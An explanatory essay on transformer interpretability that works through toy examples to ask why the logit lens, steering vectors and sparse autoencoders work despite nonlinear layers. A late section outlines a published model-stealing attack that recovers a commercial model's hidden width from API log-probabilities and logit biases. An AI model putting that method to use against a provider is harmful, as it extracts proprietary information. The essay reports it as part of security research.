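# Why the logit lens, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work although the residual stream is not linear

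## The residual stream and three methods that treat it as a sum

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. It takes a text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For each token in the text, it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates it step by step until the final version determines the prediction. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, use the term residual stream for this vector at every step.

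Three common methods work directly on the residual stream vector. The logit lens turns an unfinished version of the vector into words. A steering vector is a second vector that an experimenter adds to the first to change what the model writes. A sparse autoencoder splits the vector into a few parts from a large learned set, in the hope that each part stands for something a person can recognise. All three treat the vector as a sum whose parts can be read, added or removed separately. But the layers that process the vector are not linear, so the sum of two inputs does not generally produce the sum of their outputs. The methods' partial success therefore needs an explanation.

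### One token on its way through the network

The model first looks up the current token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token. The current token's vector becomes the first state, h₀. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that these vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

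The state then passes through a long series of sublayers, alternately attention blocks and MLP blocks (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). Both kinds change it in the same way:

h_next = h + F(norm(h))

Here F is the function the sublayer computes, and norm is a rescaling called normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that early transformers normalised the output of each block, but modern ones normalise the input. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and other models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

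Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. For the current token, an attention head computes weights for that token and each earlier one, and these weights sum to one. The head multiplies each token's normalised state by learned matrices and takes the weighted sum of the results. The block then adds together the outputs of all its heads. An MLP block handles each token separately, computing W₂ g(W₁ n), where n is the token's normalised state, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and g is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

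After the last sublayer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

A toy model with two-entry states can be followed by hand. It uses RMSNorm without learned factors, has one attention block and one MLP block, and continues "The winter was" with either "hot" or "cold". The embedding of "was" is (1, 1), which has a root mean square of 1, so normalisation doesn't change it. The attention block puts three quarters of its weight on "winter", and its matrices turn the state of "winter" into (0, 8). The other tokens contribute nothing. The block adds 0.75 × (0, 8) = (0, 6), and the state becomes h = (1, 7).

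Normalisation divides h by its root mean square, 5, so the MLP block receives (0.2, 1.4). The block has a single neuron, which passes on the first entry if it is positive and gives zero otherwise. The block multiplies that value by (5, −5) to get its output, (1, −1). Adding this to h gives (2, 6). Final normalisation divides by 4.47 and gives (0.45, 1.34). The unembedding matrix changes nothing in this toy model, so these two numbers are the scores for "hot" and "cold". Softmax gives "cold" a probability of 71%.

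The final state is exactly the sum of the embedding, the attention output and the MLP output: (1, 1) + (0, 6) + (1, −1) = (2, 6). In a transformer of any depth, the last state likewise equals the embedding plus the output of every sublayer. On this basis, and setting normalisation aside, Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel with a "deeply linear structure". Ferrando and colleagues extend the sum to the logits, splitting a token's score into one contribution from each component. In the toy example, the embedding contributes 0.22 to the score for "cold", attention 1.34 and the MLP block −0.22. However, each of these values has been divided by 4.47, and that divisor depends on all three components together.

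### Linear, affine, additive

A linear map is a function f with f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and f(ca) = c f(a), for all vectors a and b and every number c. For example, the linear map f(x, y) = (2x, x + y) sends (1, 7) to (2, 8) and (2, −1) to (4, 1). It sends the sum of these two inputs, (3, 6), to (6, 9), which is the sum of the two outputs.

An affine map is a linear map plus a constant, such as g(x, y) = (2x + 1, x + y). It fails the sum test, since g(1, 7) + g(2, −1) = (8, 9) but g(3, 6) = (7, 9). Adding (2, −1) to any input still moves the output by (4, 1), though, and this consistency is the property that matters most to someone who wants to intervene on a model.

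Normalisation is neither linear nor affine. RMSNorm sends (1, 7) and (2, 14) to the same vector, (0.2, 1.4). Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm is affine if one treats σ as a constant, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption to leave normalisation out of its equations. Treating σ as a constant is reasonable when analysing a computation that has already happened, because σ is fixed for a given input. It is less useful to an experimenter who changes the state, since σ then changes too.

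An additive update replaces h with h + F(norm(h)). It is additive because the output of F is added to h, but F itself can be any function. In the toy model, the MLP block adds (1, −1) to the state (1, 7), (5, −5) to (5, 5), and nothing to (−7, 1).

When a function is not linear, the standard local substitute is its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. For the toy's MLP step at h = (1, 7), the Jacobian's rows are (1.98, −0.14) and (−0.98, 1.14). If the first entry of h rises by 0.01, the first entry of the next state rises by about 0.0198 and the second falls by about 0.0098. Of the 1.98, exactly 1 comes from the old state, which the update carries over, and 0.98 comes from the neuron. A Jacobian describes only the effects of small changes from the state at which it was computed. If changes from that state have nearly proportional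 effects up to some stated size, the model is locally linear there up to that size.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the end of the model to a state from the middle:

LogitLens(h) = W_U norm(h)

Softmax then gives probabilities over the vocabulary. This requires no training because the normalisation and the matrix both come from the model itself. Repeating the process after every layer gives a provisional prediction for each one.

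For h = (1, 7) the normalised state is (0.2, 1.4), which softmax turns into 77% for "cold". The real output was 71%, which differs because the lens skips the MLP block. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) shows that, in general, the lens amounts to running the rest of the model with every later update set to zero. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) uses this as the definition of the lens to extend it to a chess-playing transformer. That network normalises after each sublayer, so its later normalisations would act on the state even if the later sublayers added nothing. The adapted lens keeps those normalisations and sets only the later sublayers' updates to zero.

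The lens relies on the middle layers and the output layer using the same coordinates, so a direction that the unembedding matrix decodes as "cold" must also represent "cold" several layers earlier. Barez and colleagues describe this as assuming that the state is already in the format the output layer requires. Belrose and colleagues distinguish two ways this assumption can fail. Later updates may have an average far from zero that the output layer has come to depend on, and the directions themselves may drift from layer to layer. Their alternative, the tuned lens, applies an affine map, trained for each layer, to the state before the usual decoding. The map's constant makes up for the missing average, and its matrix translates between coordinates.

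### Steering vectors

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) make a steering vector from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run both through the model, record the states at the input of one layer and subtract the second from the first. Then they multiply the difference by a coefficient, add it to the residual stream of a new prompt at the same layer, and continue the forward pass. They find the layer and the coefficient by tuning.

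Most later work averages over many pairs. In the notation of *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), slightly simplified, the recipe is:

v = mean of [A(x₊) − A(x₋)] over all pairs

h′ = h + αv

A(x) is the state at the chosen layer for the last token of x, and α sets the strength. Each pair consists of an input x₊ that shows the wanted behaviour and an input x₋ that shows its opposite. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions and takes the states at the answer letter. It randomises whether A or B is the wanted answer, because otherwise the difference might capture the letter instead of the behaviour. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that some researchers add the vector at one position and others at every token the model generates. It also describes a related method,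 inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream.

Suppose two prompts about heat leave the toy model in the states (4, 3) and (6, 5) after attention, and two prompts about cold leave it in (2, 6) and (4, 4). The means are (5, 4) for heat and (3, 5) for cold, and the steering vector is their difference, v = (2, −1). With α = 2, adding αv changes the state h = (1, 7) to (5, 5). The MLP block now adds (5, −5), the final state is (10, 0), and the model gives "hot" an 80% probability of following "The winter was".

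The steering worked, although the final state did not move by the vector that went in. The experimenter added (4, −2), and the final state moved from (2, 6) to (10, 0), a shift of (8, −6). Multiplying αv by the Jacobian gives a forecast of this shift, good at some strengths and poor at others:

| α | Shift forecast by the Jacobian | Actual shift of the final state |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−4.1, 3.1) | (−3, 2) |
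| 0.1 | (0.41, −0.31) | (0.41, −0.31) |
| 1 | (4.1, −3.1) | (4.16, −3.16) |
| 2 | (8.2, −6.2) | (8, −6) |
| 4 | (16.4, −12.4) | (13.7, −9.7) |

At α = 4, the state vector is so long that normalisation damps the effect, and at α = −1 the neuron switches off. For α between 0 and 2, someone who saw only the results might well mistake the toy model for a linear one.

The effect of a given α depends on the size of the state it acts on. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out that the scale of the residual stream varies with depth and between models, so the same α can make a small change in one layer and a large one in another. The paper therefore also reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of the state. For the toy at α = 2, this ratio is 0.63, which is large.

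Steering uses the same vector v for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the pairs v was computed from. It therefore assumes that adding v has a similar effect in many contexts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train on states recorded from a finished model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder computes an activation for each entry i in a large dictionary of "features":

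fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The decoder rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of one learned vector dᵢ per feature, plus a constant:

ĥ = b + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + …

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty, λ times the sum of all fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so that a small set of features, the sparse code, describes each state. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder vector, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every dᵢ to match. The largest of the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 are active on an average token.

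In two dimensions, a dictionary of three vectors has more vectors than the space has dimensions. Suppose the vectors are d₁ = (0, 1), d₂ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same vectors with biases of 0, −1.5 and −6.5, and the decoder's constant is zero. For h = (1, 7) the products are 7, 1 and 6.2. After the biases and ReLU, the code is (7, 0, 0), and the reconstruction is (0, 7). The squared error is 1, only 2% of the squared length of h. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.7 and the loss is 1.7. But the MLP neuron responds to the missing piece, (1, 0). If the model continues from the reconstruction instead of h, the neuron stays off and the probability of "cold" rises from 71% to 80%.

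To intervene with an SAE, an experimenter fixes one feature at a chosen value c, which researchers call clamping. If the reconstruction error stays in place, this comes to

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

which is an additive intervention like steering, except that the amount depends on how active the feature already was. Clamping the toy's second feature to 4 turns (1, 7) into (5, 7), and the output becomes "hot" at 72%. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. At ten times its highest recorded activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

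Templeton and colleagues state the two hypotheses behind the method. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal states. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than these states have dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. An SAE also assumes that few of these concepts are present at a time, so that each state is a sparse sum of their directions.

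### Three different assumptions

Each of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold. They are easy to confuse because they all sound like versions of "the residual stream is linear".

A model could store heat and cold in swapped entries until its last sublayer, which swaps them back. After "The winter was", its middle state is (7, 1), and an MLP block with two neurons can turn this into (1, 7) by adding (−6, 6). The model then predicts "cold", but the logit lens applied just before the swap gives "hot". Steering and SAEs can still work there. A steering vector computed before the swap has its entries swapped too, so it still points from cold to hot, and an SAE trained at that layer learns a swapped dictionary.

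Steering can fail even when the other two methods work, because later sublayers respond differently in different contexts. The original toy model already shows this to some extent. Adding (4, −2) to (1, 7) shifts the final state by (8, −6), but adding it to (−7, 1) shifts the final state by only (4, −2), because the neuron stays off there with or without the addition. Another neuron, active only in the second context, could cancel that shift entirely without changing the coordinates or the sparsity of the states.

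The sparse-sum assumption concerns which states occur, not what later layers do with them. No sublayers follow the last state before the final normalisation, so the logit lens is exact there by construction, and adding v shifts that state by exactly v in every context. But the states at that point might still fill the space evenly, with most of them each needing about as many dictionary vectors as the space has dimensions. An SAE would then find no short description of them.

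The methods' assumptions also differ in strength. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak linear representation hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong one, that all concepts do and the whole state is approximately a sum of them. A steering vector for politeness requires only that the weak hypothesis hold for politeness. An SAE meant to account for the whole state requires something close to the strong hypothesis.

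The update equation guarantees none of this. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt of Columbia University argues that the architecture gives no advance reason to trust any of the three methods, though he grants that additive changes seem to work to some extent. A transformer could change its coordinates between layers, respond differently to the same added vector in every sentence, and build its states from dense rather than sparse combinations of features. Trained models often do otherwise, and the architecture alone does not explain why.

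## Adding vectors does not make a model linear

Many researchers call the residual stream linear, and some treat this as a reason to trust the logit lens or steering vectors. Hewitt wrote his note to argue against that inference. The view he opposes goes back to Elhage and colleagues, though their claim was narrower than the word "linear" suggests.

### The claim in its original form

Elhage and colleagues made the familiar point that each sublayer adds its output to the stream. They also claimed that every sublayer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which they call reading, and ends by multiplying its result by another matrix before adding it back, which they call writing. Both multiplications are linear, but what a sublayer computes between them need not be, so the second claim is only about the connections between sublayers.

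One consequence of the claim is that the matrix with which one sublayer writes can be multiplied by the matrix with which a later one reads. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights. These show how strongly the later sublayer picks up the earlier one's output, however many layers lie between them. Another consequence is that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so the individual entries of the vector have no special status. Finally, a vector that one sublayer has written stays in the stream unless a later one deletes it.

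The models Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and the analysis set normalisation aside. If the attention weights in such a model are held fixed at their values from one run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Elhage and colleagues say that this doesn't extend to MLP blocks, because of the activation function, and that these blocks hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Holding the attention weights fixed is also of limited use when intervening on a model, since changing a state changes the attention weights.

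"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" is open to challenge on normalisation. It treats the division by σ, the only non-affine part of LayerNorm, as a variable scale factor, and it calls transformers unusual for having a completely linear stream. It contrasts them with ResNets, the residual networks widely used for images, which apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself or whenever a layer accesses it. But a standard transformer also applies a nonlinear function, normalisation, whenever a sublayer accesses the stream, so by this criterion its stream isn't completely linear either.

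None of this is a claim that adding a vector in the middle of a full-size model has a predictable effect. Elhage and colleagues also did not base their work on the logit lens. They noted that it exploits the same linear structure, but they preferred to trace each component's contribution to the logits through the weights, because they did not regard the residual stream as the fundamental object to study. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which studies how models recall facts, is less careful. It presents the logit lens as following from two observations, namely that the layers' outputs add up linearly in the stream and that the step from there to the logits is close to linear. Hewitt rejects this kind of justification.

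### Hewitt's argument

Hewitt begins by asking what the residual stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. One correct answer is the outputs of the sublayers, since a late state is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is 1. (Hewitt's formula omits the embedding, which belongs in the sum too, but nothing in his argument depends on it.)

Hewitt argues that adding v to the state at some layer does not just add v, or f(v) for some simple function f, to the late state. If so, writing the state as a sum does not help an experimenter predict the effect. Sublayers before the intervention keep their outputs, but every sublayer after it receives a changed input and so produces a changed output. These changes are not linear in v, mainly because of the MLP activation function and the normalisation, and to a lesser degree because attention draws on the states of other tokens. The softmax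 weights in attention also depend on the state, a nonlinearity Hewitt does not list, so adding v can change how much a head takes from each token.

Hewitt then considers networks without residual connections, where each layer's output replaces the state. The state in these networks is also a weighted sum of all the layer outputs so far, with a weight of 1 on the latest and 0 on the rest. If such a sum were enough to make a transformer linear, it would make every other neural network linear too. He concludes that the state really is a sum, but that this does not guarantee anything about what an intervention will do.

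He says the note is not about the linear representation hypothesis. A reader can therefore accept the whole argument and still believe that trained models represent politeness, for example, as a direction, but that belief needs evidence from trained models.

### One neuron is enough

A layer with a single neuron shows the problem. Suppose the state has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and the layer adds (0, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2)) to it. There is no normalisation and no attention. The experimenter starts from h = (1, 0) and adds v = (0.5, 0) up to four times:

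| Times v is added | State before the layer | Input to ReLU | State after the layer | Shift in the second entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | – |
| 1 | (1.5, 0) | −0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (3, 0) | 1 | (3, 1) | 1 |

Adding v once or twice leaves the second entry unchanged, but adding it a third or fourth time changes it, so testing only the first two additions would not reveal this change. The effect also depends on the starting point. From h = (3, 0), adding v once moves the state after the layer from (3, 1) to (3.5, 1.5), which raises the second entry by 0.5.

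Everything Elhage and colleagues say about reading and writing is true of this layer. Adding v always raises the input to ReLU by exactly 0.5, because the read is linear. The neuron's output always goes into the second entry, because the write is linear. ReLU still makes the response to v nonlinear, even though the state after the layer is exactly the state before it plus the layer's output.

Real models behave similarly, at least for some pairs of states. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". They recorded the last token's state after the first layer for both prompts. Then they moved the first state towards the second in small, equal steps and measured how far the model's final state moved.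 In a linear model, this distance would grow in proportion to the number of steps. In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, it hardly grew at first, then jumped, then levelled off. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the growth was close to proportional.

Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, using models of up to 7 billion parameters. The jump became sharper as models grew and as training went on, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how linear a model is, since the same design can be nearly linear or far from it depending on the weights. The tests covered only fairly small models, and they report that Gemma, a family of models from Google, did not show the pattern.

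### What happens to the added vector

Hewitt lists the outputs that change after an intervention, but he doesn't write out the new sum. Doing so shows something that his comparison with plain networks leaves out. Call the outputs of the sublayers after the intervention F₁ to Fₙ in the original run and F₁′ to Fₙ′ in the changed run. The late states are then

h_late = h + F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ

h′_late = h + v + F₁′ + F₂′ + … + Fₙ′

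and the difference between them is

h′_late − h_late = v + (F₁′ − F₁) + (F₂′ − F₂) + … + (Fₙ′ − Fₙ)

This holds exactly, whatever the sublayers compute. The added vector reaches the late state with a weight of 1, together with the changes it causes on the way. In the one-neuron example, adding v three times shifts the state by (1.5, 0) + (0, 0.5).

A plain network has no such term. Without its residual connection, the one-neuron layer would output only (0, ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 2)), and from (1, 0) the first two additions of v would not change the output. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) draws this contrast for image networks. A late state in a residual network equals an earlier state plus the outputs of the layers in between, while in a plain network it is the earlier state multiplied by a series of matrices, if one ignores the activation functions.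 Hewitt is right that both kinds of network allow a weighted sum, but the weights matter, because when later layers do not respond to v, it still reaches the final state of a residual network but is lost in a plain one.

The term also depends on the state passing from layer to layer unscaled, as it does in standard transformers. Kaiming He and colleagues show that if each layer first multiplies the old state by a factor λ, a vector added earlier is multiplied by the factor of every layer it passes through. With λ = 0.5, ten layers would reduce v to about a thousandth of its length.

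On its own, this exact formula is of little use to an experimenter. Any plain layer G whose input and output have the same length can be written in residual form by defining F(x) = G(x) − x. The formula then holds for the plain network too, except that every F now contains a term that removes the old state. A sublayer in a real residual network can also remove the old state, but it has to compute the removal with its own weights. Two neurons are enough to do this for one entry. A layer that adds (ReLU(−h₁) − ReLU(h₁), 0) sets the first entry to zero, whatever the experimenter has put there. The formula still contains v, but the next term cancels it.

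Trained models contain sublayers of this kind. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of one first-layer attention head through a four-layer language model. Almost all of it remained in the stream until the end of the second layer. In the third layer, six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and removed about 91% of it. To check that these six heads were reacting to the first-layer head, the researchers hid its output from them. About 91% of the output then remained after the third layer's attention block, compared with 12% in the normal run.

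The same experiment shows how the sum can mislead. Direct logit attribution splits a token's score by component. By this measure, the first-layer head helped the model prefer "bottom" to "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text, its apparent contribution stayed the same. Although the arithmetic was correct, the head was not using the prompt to choose the word, and later heads cancelled much of what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some heads and neurons clear the stream in this way, which is why they said that information persists unless a later layer deletes it. The evidence here comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that deletion happens but not how common it is.

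*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured more broadly how much of a vector's direction survives, in a model with the same twelve-layer architecture as GPT-2 small. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time the model produced its prediction, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. The formula gives v a weight of 1 in both cases, so it does not predict this difference.

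Later changes can also outweigh v without cancelling it. In the toy model with "hot" and "cold", the steering vector had a length of about 4.5, but the change it caused in the MLP block's output had a length of about 5.7. The size of the states can also grow exponentially with depth when a model normalises only the inputs of its sublayers, according to *Peri-LN* (2025), a study of where to place normalisation. The final normalisation divides by the size of the whole state, so an early vector may remain intact but have little influence on the prediction.

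Normalisation puts a weak limit on the later changes. RMSNorm gives every sublayer a vector of about the same length before the learned factors apply, so for given weights the sublayer's output has a maximum size. A large enough v must therefore outweigh all later changes combined. But the final state then points almost exactly along v whatever the text was, and the model makes nearly the same prediction everywhere. At the strengths an experimenter would want to use, the limit helps only if it happens to be small, which depends on the trained weights.

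### Linear reads and linear writes

Hewitt also rejects the terms "linear read" and "linear write". An MLP block starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, W₁, but he argues that starting with a linear step does not make a function any more linear. With enough neurons, the block can approximate very complicated functions.

Hewitt considers one possible defense of the term empty, namely that a linear read at least tells us what a block ignores. A vector that W₁ maps to zero cannot affect any neuron, but a full-rank matrix maps only the zero vector to zero. (He names W₂, but the remark fits W₁, which multiplies the input.) He is probably right about MLP blocks in practice, as they usually have several times more neurons than the stream has dimensions.

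The answer has more force for attention heads. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, out of hundreds or thousands in the stream. A given head's read matrices therefore ignore most directions. Adding a vector to a token's stream in one of these directions can change only the scale of what the head reads from that token, through the normalisation. However, this is guaranteed only for a single head, not for a whole layer. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied typically had twelve heads of 64 dimensions each. Together these heads have as many dimensions as the stream, so the block as a whole may ignore nothing.

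Hewitt gives the formula for an MLP block's output as Norm(W₂ σ(W₁x)), where σ is the activation function. Because the normalisation comes last, the output is nonlinear even in the neurons' activations. Hewitt therefore denies that the block writes a sum of the columns of W₂, each weighted by one neuron's activation, although its output looks like one. He says such a sum would be mildly interesting, even though the activations depend nonlinearly on the state.

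That formula does not fit most models. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) distinguishes two current designs. Pre-LN, which is common, normalises only the input of each sublayer. Peri-LN, used in OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalises both the input and the output. In a Pre-LN model, the output of W₂ is added directly to the stream, so the write is exactly linear in the neuron activations, though still not in the state. Hewitt's objection applies to Peri-LN models, but even there the output normalisation divides the whole sum by a single number. Each neuron therefore still writes in a fixed direction, and only the size of its contribution depends on the other neurons.

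Oskin calculated from the weights alone which direction in the stream should most strongly activate a chosen neuron in layer ten, then added a vector in that direction at layer eight. The neuron's write direction promotes the word "around". The added vector raised the neuron's activation by about 24 standard deviations and moved "around" from rank 1,116 to rank 32 among the model's predictions. With the neuron's output switched off, the same vector had about a tenth of that effect. Across twelve neurons, the chosen neuron accounted for 86% of the effect on average. When Oskin estimated the direction from recorded activations instead, the figure was 55%.

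So Hewitt goes too far if he means that linear reads and writes are of no use at all. Oskin used them to choose which vector to try, and that vector worked better than one derived from data. But they don't guarantee that the layers in between will preserve the vector or that the neuron will dominate the result, so Oskin had to measure both.

### Models that do not use weights of 1

The plain sum is a design choice, and some recent models depart from it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that adding all outputs with equal weight makes the states grow with depth and dilutes each layer's contribution. In their design, each layer receives a weighted combination of the earlier outputs, with weights computed by a softmax. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that uses a version of this design. The model adds outputs in the ordinary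 way within blocks of eight sublayers, but weights the blocks separately for each token. A vector added to one block's output will reach later sublayers with a different weight for each token, and may also change those weights.

DeepSeek-V4, a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps several parallel streams for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the update as

X_next = B X + C F(A X)

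where X holds the parallel streams as rows, A combines them into one input for the sublayer F, C distributes the output among them, and B mixes the old streams with one another. All three matrices depend partly on the current state. The old state therefore no longer passes through unchanged, and adding v can alter the mixing as well as the sublayer outputs. Something of the original sum remains, though. The design requires each column of B to sum to one, so mixing leaves the total of all the streams the same. A vector added to one stream stays in that total with a weight of 1, even as its parts move between streams.

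An argument that starts from the plain sum needs revision for each of these designs, before anyone even considers the nonlinear sublayers.

### Judging methods by their results

Hewitt objects to using the architecture as a justification for the methods, not to the methods themselves. For example, the architecture does not guarantee that the logit lens shows what the model is about to output. That would require a linear relation between the middle layers and the last one, but only the step from the last state to the logits is linear, normalisation aside. Hewitt suspects that residual connections help explain why additive interventions partly work. He also raises the possibility that researchers like these interventions partly for aesthetic reasons.

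He proposes judging each method by what it achieves instead. For steering, he suggests testing whether it works better than prompting the model, or than repeating the reinforcement learning that shaped its behaviour. More generally, he asks for methods that researchers can prove, or show in experiments, to be more precise and to generalise better.

Linearity can also be measured. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, compared the states of successive layers in GPT, LLaMA and other models and found an almost perfect linear relation, with a similarity score of 0.99. This is compatible with Hewitt's claim that a layer's state is not a linear function of the previous layer's, because if a layer adds a short vector to a long one, the new state will resemble the old one however nonlinear the addition is. The score fell when they removed the part of the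 state that the residual connection carries over, and they explain this by the small size of the layers' own outputs. The score also describes states that occur in normal use, and adding a vector may create a state that does not.

*Activation Transport Operators* (2025) proposes a finer test, which fits a linear map to predict a later state from an earlier one and checks the prediction for individual features, including by removing them. If the map predicts a feature well, the model has carried it forward linearly; otherwise, later layers have built the feature or recomputed it nonlinearly. The result can differ between features, which a general statement about the residual stream would hide.

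Hewitt's argument is stronger against the claim that a method must work because the residual stream is a sum than against treating the sum as a reason to try additive methods first. An added vector stays in the residual stream unless later layers remove it, so such methods are a sensible guess. His comparison with prompting suits steering, which aims to change behaviour, but not the logit lens and SAEs, which are meant to reveal what a state contains. A method could do that well without giving any better control than a prompt.

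## What the linear output layer guarantees

After the final normalisation, a standard transformer only multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix and applies softmax. The architecture therefore guarantees that each token's logit is an exact linear function of the normalised state. Extending this guarantee from individual tokens to concepts, or to earlier layers, takes further assumptions.

### Differences between log-probabilities

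Write n for the final normalised state and w_t for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to token t. The logit of t is then w_t · n. Softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, and this sum cancels when one compares two tokens a and b:

log P(a) − log P(b) = (w_a − w_b) · n

The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities is a linear function of n for every pair of tokens and every text, whatever the weights. In the toy model of the first section, n was (0.45, 1.34) and the unembedding matrix left it unchanged, so the log-probability of "cold" exceeded that of "hot" by 0.89. Each time (0, 1) is added to n, this difference rises by exactly 1. The probability of "cold" is not linear in n, and two such additions raise it from 71% to 87% and then to 95%. The difference is also not linear in the state before normalisation.

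The output layer also restricts the logits of all tokens together. The unembedding matrix has one column per entry of n, and every vector of logits is a weighted sum of these columns. The smallest LLaMA model has states with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its logit vectors span at most 4,096 of 32,000 dimensions. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) points out that this limits which next-token distributions a model can produce.

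Outsiders have used the same restriction to measure models whose developers kept the size secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected logit vectors for many random prompts into one matrix. The rank of that matrix, meaning the number of independent directions among its columns, cannot exceed the width of the model (the number of entries in its state) and in practice nearly always equals it. Rounding errors distort the count, so they looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of significant singular values stopped growing at 2,048 however many prompts they added. For GPT-2 small, they measured 757 instead of 768, because about a dozen of its directions are too weak to detect at ordinary numerical precision.

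Commercial services did not return full logit vectors. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability cancelled the softmax sum, as in the formula above, and left a difference of logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary, they found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, at a cost of one and two dollars respectively. OpenAI confirmed both widths and their figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, but asked them not to publish the last. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated that width at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make the attack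 harder, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes changing the logits slightly to hide their rank.

The attack requires no knowledge of what a model represents. It would recover the width of a transformer with random weights as easily as that of a trained one, so the guarantee alone is not evidence that a model represents politeness or gender as a direction.

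### From tokens to concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, set out what more a concept requires. They specify a concept such as male⇒female by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The output layer already provides a direction for each pair, for example w_queen − w_king. By their definition, the concept has a direction for reading if the differences for all the pairs are positive multiples of a single vector r. It then follows at once from the formula for two tokens that

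log P(queen) − log P(king) = α r · n

and likewise for every other pair, with a positive number α that depends on the pair. The proof is short because the definition already assumes that the pairs agree. The architecture doesn't ensure this. It would equally permit a model in which w_woman − w_man is perpendicular to w_queen − w_king.

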